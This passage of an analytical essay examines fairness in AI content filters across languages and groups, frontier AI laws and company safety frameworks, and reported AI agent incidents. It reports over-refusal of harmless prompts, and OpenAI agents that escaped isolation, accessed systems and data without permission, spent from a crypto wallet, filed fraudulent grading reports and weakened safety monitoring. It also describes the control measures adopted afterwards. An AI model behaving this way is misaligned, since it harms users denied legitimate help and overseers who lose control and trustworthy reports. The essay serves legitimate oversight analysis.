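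Scores can also be too high or too low across a whole language. Suppose every message in B scored 25 points less than in the table. At the original cut-off of 50, the filter would block 7 harmless messages, almost as few as in A, and miss 70 harmful ones. An operator who counted only complaints about wrongful blocks would think the filter worked well for B's speakers. Giving B its own cut-off would correct the shift, but the operator would need enough labelled messages in B to find the right one, and the original problem was a shortage of those messages.

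### Five open systems in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston looked for these failures in five systems that anyone can download: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and another guard model, PolyGuard. They used public tests of hate-speech detection in eleven languages, with cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. The harmless ones resembled hate, for example because they quoted abuse to condemn it. Ordinary messages would set off far fewer false alarms than these.

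The systems were compared with how well individual native speakers had labelled the same cases. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse, by between 6 and 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers had mislabelled 55 percent of the harmless cases as hateful.

The table gives the error rates of the two strongest systems in four of the languages, in percent.

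| Language | Larger Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Larger Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi, so Arabic speakers faced both kinds of error. Native speakers sorted the cases with 86 percent accuracy, so the cases were readable.

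The Hindi test cases were written in Latin letters, as Hindi speakers often type online. Both guard models wrongly flagged harmless cases least often in Hindi and missed hateful ones most often, much like the results for language B after the shift. The word list's Hindi entries were all in Devanagari, the usual script, so it flagged none of the Hindi cases, harmless or hateful.

The toxicity classifier's scores differed between languages, so the same cut-off produced different errors in each. Its typical score for a harmless case, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 54 percent of the hate in French and 25 percent in Portuguese, but flagged more harmless cases in Portuguese. In both languages, its ability to rank hateful cases above harmless ones was close to chance.

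With stronger models, the gap in ranking score between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the larger one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. The average score in nine of the languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger one and PolyGuard, but scores in Arabic and Hindi hardly changed. No system scored above 0.59 in either language except the classifier, which reached 0.64 in Hindi. PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi, so developers overlooking these languages does not fully explain the gap.

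These results warrant caution. Sabadin and Harding co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior online, and Kingston advises it, so all three stand to gain if people accept their diagnosis. However, they tested only public systems on public data, and they released their code. More importantly, the three guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech, so their error rates here are poor evidence of how they perform in a chatbot. The differences between languages are somewhat better evidence, though the cases also varied by language. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, and speakers of low-resource languages may well fare worse.

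Sabadin and colleagues propose that filters look for acts, such as demanding money, asking for secrecy or isolating someone, because people do these things in every language. The idea is sensible, but they haven't tested it, and they found no suitable test cases for grooming or scams in any language. To recognize these acts, a filter would also need to read more of the conversation around a message, so people would have to give up more privacy to get a fairer filter.

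### Harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai

Astroware tested HaloGuard on the task it was built for, telling harmful chatbot requests from harmless ones, and broke down the errors by language group. These are the results for the larger of HaloGuard's two versions, in percent.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| European and Semitic | 12.7 | 1.3 |
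| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic-script | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| Southeast Asian | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| Indic | 60.7 | 9.3 |

The labels of the last two rows are probably too broad. The report's overall averages are consistent with a test in 17 languages, where Hindi was the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. If so, the figures don't cover Bengali or Vietnamese. They still show poor results for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The test includes many prompts written to be hard to classify, so a Hindi speaker asking for a recipe is less likely to be wrongly flagged than one asking about a drug's side effects. If a provider counted wrong flags toward account bans, Hindi speakers would lose accounts more often than English speakers for the same conduct.

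Astroware attributes HaloGuard's weaker results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to a shortage of harmful examples in the training data. Such examples made up 28.7 percent of the Indic data and 30.1 percent of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4 percent of the English data, partly because the AI translation models refused to translate some of the harmful material. But the share was even lower for the European languages (26.7 percent), for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4 percent) and for the Arabic-script languages (27.7 percent), and HaloGuard did far better in all of those. A shortage of harmful examples also doesn't readily explain why a filter would flag too much harmless text. The cause may be the quality of the translations or the model that Astroware started from, but the published figures aren't enough to determine it.

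Astroware used an AI model to check that each harmful prompt in its training data kept its meaning in translation. In a trial in Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks and a manual review found accurate. Astroware then switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. That was probably the right decision, but the languages that most needed careful checking got less of it.

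### Commercial models in low-resource languages

The best commercial models are much better than open guard models at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested both in ten languages, including Amharic and isiZulu. An AI model wrote short scenarios set in the countries concerned, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each, and native speakers checked the content and the translations. When asked to label prompts safe or unsafe, nearly half of the guard models scored 53 or lower out of 100 on a measure that reflects both harmful prompts missed and harmless prompts wrongly flagged. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Google made far fewer errors of both kinds, although one of DeepSeek's scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

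The researchers also had several models answer the prompts, and another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
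| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The grader comes from the same model family as the winner, GPT-5.6 Luna, which may have helped Luna a little. But the gap between Luna and Llama is too large for that to explain.

Many of the weaker models' answers were garbled or incomplete text that neither helped nor refused, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". A test that only counts whether a model helped with something harmful would record a garbled answer as a success. But such an answer is useless to someone who asks in Wolof how to leave a violent husband, and a model that withholds harmful help only because its Wolof is poor may start to give it once its Wolof improves.

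These results mean that protection depends partly on money. A company that can pay to run a leading model on every message can give its Yoruba-speaking customers nearly the protection that English speakers get. A small firm in Ibadan that relies on a free guard model can't, so its customers are less protected. Bilingual people can often switch to English when a filter fails them, so most of the burden falls on those who speak only the local language, often people with less schooling.

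Some models, however, are less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They ran each model at several settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. Grok accounts for 16 of the 22, so the finding is largely about one developer. Across all its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. The researchers found that failure to understand the Bengali prompts explained very little of this difference. GPT models showed the expected pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

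The choice of developer can matter more than the choice of language, at least for how often harmful answers get through. Zhang and colleagues did not measure wrongful refusals, and a model that is safer in Bengali only because it refuses more requests of every kind would not help Bengali speakers much. They also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages. The same prompt was more likely to get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next, which makes the protection less reliable.

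### How much better data helps

Azime and colleagues used part of their material to train other models. One small model, Tiny Aya Earth, improved from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100 at telling safe from unsafe prompts in the African languages. A guard model with 270 million parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. The best open model at this task, which its developers had already adapted to African languages, scored 90.6.

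The researchers had only about 1,000 training prompts in each language, plus a larger synthetic set, and three native speakers labelled the prompts for each country. Any large developer could afford this, so some of the inequality between languages comes from choices about where to spend money rather than from technical limits.

But even with better data, the small guard model still did better in English than in the African languages. Another model, given the same kind of training, improved mainly in English and got worse at identifying the type of harm in a prompt. The training and test prompts also came from the same process, so the gains on messages from real users may be smaller. HaloGuard also suggests that better data may not be enough, since Astroware deliberately balanced harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages and still got the results in Hindi and Thai.

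Safety filters even interfered with this research. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 to write their scenarios partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive local subjects. Some of the models they considered for grading the answers also blocked the material to be graded.

### The group a text is about

A message can also trigger a filter because of the group it mentions, however well the filter handles the language. A Mexican teacher and a Canadian teacher may ask the same question in English, except that one asks about Mexicans and the other about Canadians, and get different answers.

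Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusals depend on the group targeted. They inserted each of 41 groups into 800 English requests for hateful or demeaning text and sent the results to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All three models refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about any other religious group. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals in each model. Requests about Americans, Canadians and the French got the fewest refusals of any nationality. Gemini and Llama also refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

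Every request in that experiment was harmful, so more refusals meant more protection, but refusals of harmless requests are a burden. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 21 open-weight models, again in English, and found that some refused harmless prompts about the same prominent groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those that mentioned Latinos. An older Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A model that refuses prompts because they name a group will block some antisemitism, but it will also block Jews who want to talk about their own lives.

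People with disabilities got weaker protection. Airavata, a model developed for India, produced harmful text for 9 percent of the prompts attacking people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any of the models. Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training has concentrated on prejudices that get more public attention. Their findings on harmful text are less certain than those on wrongful refusals, because the ratings from the two AI models they used as judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals but often differed on harmfulness.

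Across the models, the rate of wrongful refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (r = −0.03). On one set of prompts, Airavata refused 40.7 percent of the harmless ones and still complied with 11.7 percent of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1 percent on both. Moving a single filter's cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, whereas a developer who trains a better model can reduce both. A provider therefore can't justify every wrongful refusal as necessary for safety.

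Commercial filters have made similar mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google sister company. The services relied heavily on words such as "black" to detect hate. They flagged people arguing against hate speech or using a reclaimed slur about themselves, and missed veiled hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others. The software the researchers could date was from 2023, so the services may have improved since.

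### African American English

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from two 2019 studies, both recounted by Sabadin and colleagues. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections. Some of the bias began with the people who had labelled the tweets. When Sap's team told labellers which dialect an author was probably using, the labellers called fewer of the tweets offensive.

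English has more training data than any other language, so an overall shortage of English data can't explain why filters misjudged one of its dialects. A developer who collects more text without changing how people label it may therefore repeat the mistake.

The 2026 research on this dialect studied chat models, and its findings differ from those on filters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared how models responded when users stated their identity and when only their dialect suggested it. Two open-weight models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the messages instead contained cues of African American or Singaporean English, the models refused less and gave less cautious, more negative answers, particularly on politics and religion. If that holds more widely, speakers of these dialects now get fewer refusals than they once might have, but also less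 protection. The researchers wrote the dialect cues themselves, and real speakers' messages would vary much more.

Models may also correct the dialect. In an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred to continue a real tweet in standard American English, though its author hadn't written that way. In such a case, a person who wants help with her own writing gets it back in a dialect she didn't use, even though no filter has blocked her.

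### Rules that differ by country

A filter can block speech because a government requires it, as well as by mistake. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard for those services, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it is supposed to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it is supposed to answer, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

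The second target is a good idea in itself, because it stops a provider from refusing everything political just to be safe. But the standard's list of harms includes political speech that many other countries protect. A Chinese user who wants to criticize the government bears a burden that false-positive rates don't measure, because the standard doesn't count blocking that criticism as an error.

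Such rules can affect people outside the country that made them. A start-up in Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model may get some of its political refusals, and one that uses an American model gets an American company's idea of what is harmful. Azime and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by consulting two experts on AI governance in Africa when they drew up their categories of harm. Models sorted prompts into those categories poorly, and every score was below 60 out of 100.

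European law focuses more on whether filters work. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, and Britain's Online Safety Act requires assessments of its own. Sabadin and colleagues want both sets of assessments to cover performance in each language that a service's users speak. The EU act partly addresses this by requiring the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language of the member states. Arabic isn't one of them, so a platform can comply fully without revealing how well its filter works for the millions of people in Europe who write in it.

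## Scrutiny of the AI developers themselves

European platform law makes the largest companies publish figures about their filters. The EU, California and New York go further with AI developers, requiring the largest to explain how they keep their models from causing a disaster. These AI laws are the strongest evidence against the charge that monitoring falls on the weak, since they apply to only a few very rich companies.

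### Three laws with size thresholds

All three laws start from the compute that went into training a model. California and New York add a revenue test.

| | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10²⁵ operations | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue | no test | over $500 million for the main duties | over $500 million |
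| Main duties | test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
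| Status | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | in force since January 2026 | takes effect January 1, 2027 |

At the practical speed used earlier for an H100, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A company paying $2 per chip-hour would spend about $139 million to reach the American threshold and $14 million to reach the European one, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A California developer that passes the compute test but not the revenue test must publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to write a framework.

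OpenAI regards itself as covered. In May, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit California's law and the code of practice that accompanies the EU act. This framework uses the legal compute thresholds, while the older Preparedness Framework, which guides the company's own decisions, does not. Anthropic has a similar compliance document, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that part of it follows the wording of California's law almost exactly. Google, Meta and xAI are almost certainly covered by all three laws as well. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so Google can't avoid the American laws by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, but their coverage also depends on how much compute they have used on their own models, which outsiders mostly have to estimate.

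Mistral has probably trained models above the European threshold, but its 2025 sales were too low for California's main duties. DeepSeek shows how a capable model can fall below both compute thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters active at each step × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of one. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The European Commission can add such a model to its list if it is unusually capable. California has no equivalent power, and a start-up that had raised $3 billion but sold nothing would also avoid its main duties, however much compute it used.

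The laws are very good at sparing small firms, but they miss a few strong ones. Their criteria for whom to scrutinize come closer to the capacity standard than almost anything else in AI monitoring.

### Promises the companies write themselves

In California, each of these companies writes its own framework describing which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The state can fine a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but it doesn't set a safety standard that all of them must meet, so vague commitments are hard to enforce.

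*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, so developers could have had much better frameworks using only commitments that already existed.

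Much of the weakness was in the wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, often without naming who could order a pause. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

The grades measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, also co-wrote the earlier proposal that the grading standard came from. A young industry was always likely to score badly when compared with nuclear power. But the complaint about discretion doesn't depend on the exact scores, because a regulator can't easily prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something.

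Companies can also change the promises. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn what had changed. For each pair of versions, the strict "silent revision rate" is

(changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) / all material changes.

The strict rate counts changes that the developer described only in general terms or left out, while the lenient rate counts only those it left out. When OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework, for example, it made 42 material changes. It described 18 clearly, referred to 14 in general terms and left out 10, so the strict rate was 57 percent and the lenient rate 24 percent. Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, the strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent.

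Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. The strict rate was 70 percent for weakened commitments and 52 percent for strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger level partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It dropped the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, showing every edit, but not of the largest, where the strict rate was 67 percent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

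The lenient figure is more reliable because the checks agreed far better with the final codes on whether a company had mentioned a change at all than on whether it had described the change clearly or vaguely. Claude models did much of the initial coding and all of the independent checks, and no second person coded the data. Using Claude to judge revisions by Anthropic, its developer, also creates a potential conflict of interest. Not every weakening is a bad idea, since a company may drop a test that no longer provides useful information.

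When a company changes its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code asks for a changelog, and the company must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Neither requires the company to list every change. Zhu proposes that both should. This would take a developer very little effort, because software can produce a marked-up copy automatically.

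In California, a $1 million fine for a proven violation is only 0.2 percent of annual sales for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is negligible for Google. The European maximum of 3 percent of annual sales would be a substantial penalty for any company.

### Before a model has customers

A developer's strongest model usually runs inside the company before anyone can buy it. At that stage the model has no customers to identify, and if the developer owns its data centers, no compute provider is monitoring it either. The model may also be at its least reliable, because its safety training isn't finished.

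OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release. A Japanese account of it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how much a model can do before release. In one research project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems.

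During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other left messages in an internal service for storing software packages and reached the internet through it. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on July 5, a day after the service failed. Because no outside user was involved, identity checks and account bans could not have prevented the break-in.

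OpenAI then began publishing cases of misbehavior, and had published 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. One model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. On June 26, another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it. OpenAI found out in September. In October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

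The delays also affected outsiders. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. California's 15-day reporting deadline might not have helped, because it runs from the day the company discovers the incident. The law also defines critical incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an unauthorized download might not qualify. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

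OpenAI's list is long partly because the company publishes one. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing, and a developer that disclosed nothing would look better than either company. Chan quotes the analyst Lian Jye Su, who welcomed OpenAI's disclosure process but noted that it was still "internal and voluntary".

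That may be changing. On November 18, California's attorney general said the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The state may count incidents differently from OpenAI, so the gap between its 80 and OpenAI's 19 doesn't prove that the company hid 61 cases. But a government is now using the courts against one of the most powerful developers over what happened inside the company, and that kind of enforcement would count against the charge.

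### The pauses and the new controls

OpenAI has also given up training time. On August 18 it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety work.

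OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards for a model at that level during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The pause is therefore some evidence that a company's own framework can influence what it does, though the break-in would have been a good reason to pause anyway.

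In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated a smaller escape. On September 20, an agent in training had found a badly configured part of the network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent continued working for 2.5 hours. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) connects the case with efforts by US lawmakers to require kill switches.

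The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and its monitors cover everything the frontier research models do. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to give the order, which was most of the problem in September. Work now also pauses automatically, without waiting for an order, when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

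OpenAI's employees have lost some freedom too, which partly addresses Howard's complaint about insiders. Their everyday models now have the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public version, and the company monitors all internal use of its frontier models. Researchers still work with models that haven't had their final safety training, so the complaint is out of date for most of OpenAI's staff but not all.

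However, all these controls are internal to OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decision. If employees disagree about whether to publish an incident, the advisory group decides. OpenAI also wants "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

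### What an outside auditor could add

A framework describes what a company intends to do, and the report it publishes with a new model describes what it found. The company chooses what to include in both. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether it left out bad results, and how it uses models it hasn't released.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of whole companies rather than single models. An auditor who tested only a finished model would have learned nothing about the software package service that OpenAI's agents misused in July. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see how a company trains its models, divides up its compute and makes decisions. They would cover misuse by customers, misbehavior by the models, theft, and wider social harms such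 as addiction to AI. (Measuring how monitoring treats different groups of users would take other data.)

They define four levels of assurance. The first, which they recommend for frontier AI in general, is the best of current practice. At the second level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and examine the company more broadly. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, for technical and organizational reasons. An audit would expire when the facts behind it changed, because a model can change within days.

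Several people behind the proposal work for organizations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They stand to benefit from more audits, but they also know from experience what companies withhold.

Those three organizations and Goodfire have since begun work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, says they will independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring, and its models' alignment (whether the models behave as the company intends). The protocols provide for a secure workplace at OpenAI, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a process for settling disputes. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already published their own reports on the July break-in.

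This is much more than outsiders could see a year earlier, but it is still a pilot that OpenAI agreed to, and other developers can decline to follow. Brundage and colleagues want a public-private body to supervise the auditors, like the one that supervises the accountants of American listed companies. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

### The evidence each side holds

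The public knows far less about what happens inside OpenAI than the company can find out about its customers.

| | A developer examining an ordinary user | The public examining a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Records of conduct | prompts, answers and account data, often for at least 30 days | frameworks, reports on new models, and incidents the company has found and published |
| Who chooses what to examine | the developer | mostly the developer |
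| Who writes the rules | the developer | lawmakers in outline, the developer in detail |
| Usual consequence of a breach | a warning or a ban, sometimes within minutes | bad publicity, or a fine after a long legal process |

Regulators know somewhat more about AI developers than the public does. California's emergency services office receives incident reports, along with regular summaries of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the companies write these summaries themselves, while a developer examining a user can read the original conversation.

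Some of this difference is reasonable. Closing an account is a much smaller step than stopping a company's research, and it needs less proof. A developer's records also contain its customers' secrets, so they should not all be made public. But if scrutiny should rise with the capacity to do harm, a company running thousands of agents ought to have better outside checks than a freelancer. A suspicious prompt may now set off a filter at once, while OpenAI took months to find some of its own agents' break-ins, and outsiders had to wait until OpenAI told them.

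### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. A description of a training method can be worth billions to a competitor, and a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Brundage and colleagues accept both points, so they prefer audits to publishing more. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets with accountants, potential buyers and security testers.

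The harder objection to letting auditors examine a model's internals is security, because each extra person with access is someone a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Having auditors work on site reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Still, a developer that lets thousands of employees use an unreleased model has a weak case that a dozen vetted auditors would make it unsafe.

The objection about cost has more to do with fairness. If the lawyers, tests and auditors that a law requires cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent. Small banks had the same disadvantage with identity checks. So even a law that spares start-ups can help the biggest companies against their nearest challengers above the threshold.

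Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the problem will grow as compute gets cheaper, because a fixed threshold will cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, the $14 million training run that reaches the EU threshold today would cost about $2.4 million in five years. The objection applies less to the California and New York laws, because a small company would still fall below the revenue threshold. Ball wants the law to regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, and to cover the models they use only internally.

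His own plan might favor large firms in another way. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that volunteered for closer oversight, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A company that couldn't afford certification would lack that protection and have fewer lawyers to defend it.

One remedy would be to charge developers for audits in proportion to their revenue or training compute, and pay the auditors from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues want to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them, though they don't propose this scheme. A common fund could reduce that dependence while moving most of the cost to the developers with the most compute.

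## How to audit where scrutiny falls

An auditor has to compare groups of users to find out whether, for example, Hindi speakers lose their accounts more often than English speakers. Confirming that OpenAI runs the safety tests it promised wouldn't reveal such a difference, and neither would Anthropic's ban totals.

### Steps and measures

For one developer's misuse monitoring, the audit could go like this:

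1. Name the groups before looking at any results. They might be speakers of ten languages, holders of different passports, or individual subscribers and large firms doing similar work. An auditor who picks the groups afterward can nearly always find two that look unequal.
2. List every check and who is exempt from it, including exemptions that customers negotiate privately.
3. Test the filters on harmless and harmful prompts for each group.
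4. Collect records of warnings, bans, appeals and restored accounts.
5. Compare the groups, allowing for chance and for differences in what they ask.
6. Publish each rate with the number of cases behind it, including the comparisons that found no difference.

The auditor calculates most of these measures separately for each group.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | harmless items flagged ÷ harmless items tested |
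| Miss rate | harmful items let through ÷ harmful items tested |
| Gap | rate in the worst-served group − rate in the best-served group |
| Appeal reversal rate | bans reversed ÷ appeals decided |
| Time to restored access | median days from a wrongful ban to the return of the account |
| Share of accounts monitored | monitored accounts ÷ all accounts |
| Share of use monitored | requests from monitored accounts ÷ all requests |

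The appeal figures are easy to misread because they leave out people who never appeal. Suppose a developer wrongly bans 100 English speakers and 100 Hausa speakers, and that appeals always reach the right result. Of the wrongly banned English speakers, 80 appeal, along with 120 English speakers who deserved their bans. Only 20 of the wrongly banned Hausa speakers appeal, perhaps because the form is in English, along with 30 Hausa speakers who deserved their bans. The reversal rate is 40 percent in both groups, but four times as many English speakers get their accounts back. To catch this, the auditor would have to review a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

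Waiting times have a similar problem. If four wrongly banned people return after two days and six never return, the median wait among those who returned is two days, although most of the group lost their accounts for good. The share of wrongly banned people who are back within a week and within a month is a better measure.

### Accounts monitored and use monitored

Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 small accounts, which together make 20 percent of all requests, and exempts 50 large firms, which make the other 80 percent. It monitors 99.5 percent of its accounts but only 20 percent of requests. The average exempt firm makes 800 times as many requests as the average small account.

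The provider could truthfully announce either figure. The first describes who bears the burden, at least if each account belongs to one person. The second better indicates how much misuse the monitoring could find. If misuse were equally likely in every request, there would be four-fifths of it that the monitoring could not detect. The firms' own security staff might prevent some of that, but the provider would have to rely on what they reported.

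Counting people gives a third result. If each exempt firm has 5,000 employees who use the model, the provider monitors 10,000 of 260,000 people, or under 4 percent.

Few exemptions cover every check, so the auditor should count each check separately. Anthropic, for example, runs live classifiers even for business customers whose prompts it doesn't store. If the 50 firms had that arrangement, the results would look like this.

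| Check | Share of accounts | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Live filter | 100% | 100% |
| Storage and human review by the provider | 99.5% | 20% |

### Gaps that come from chance

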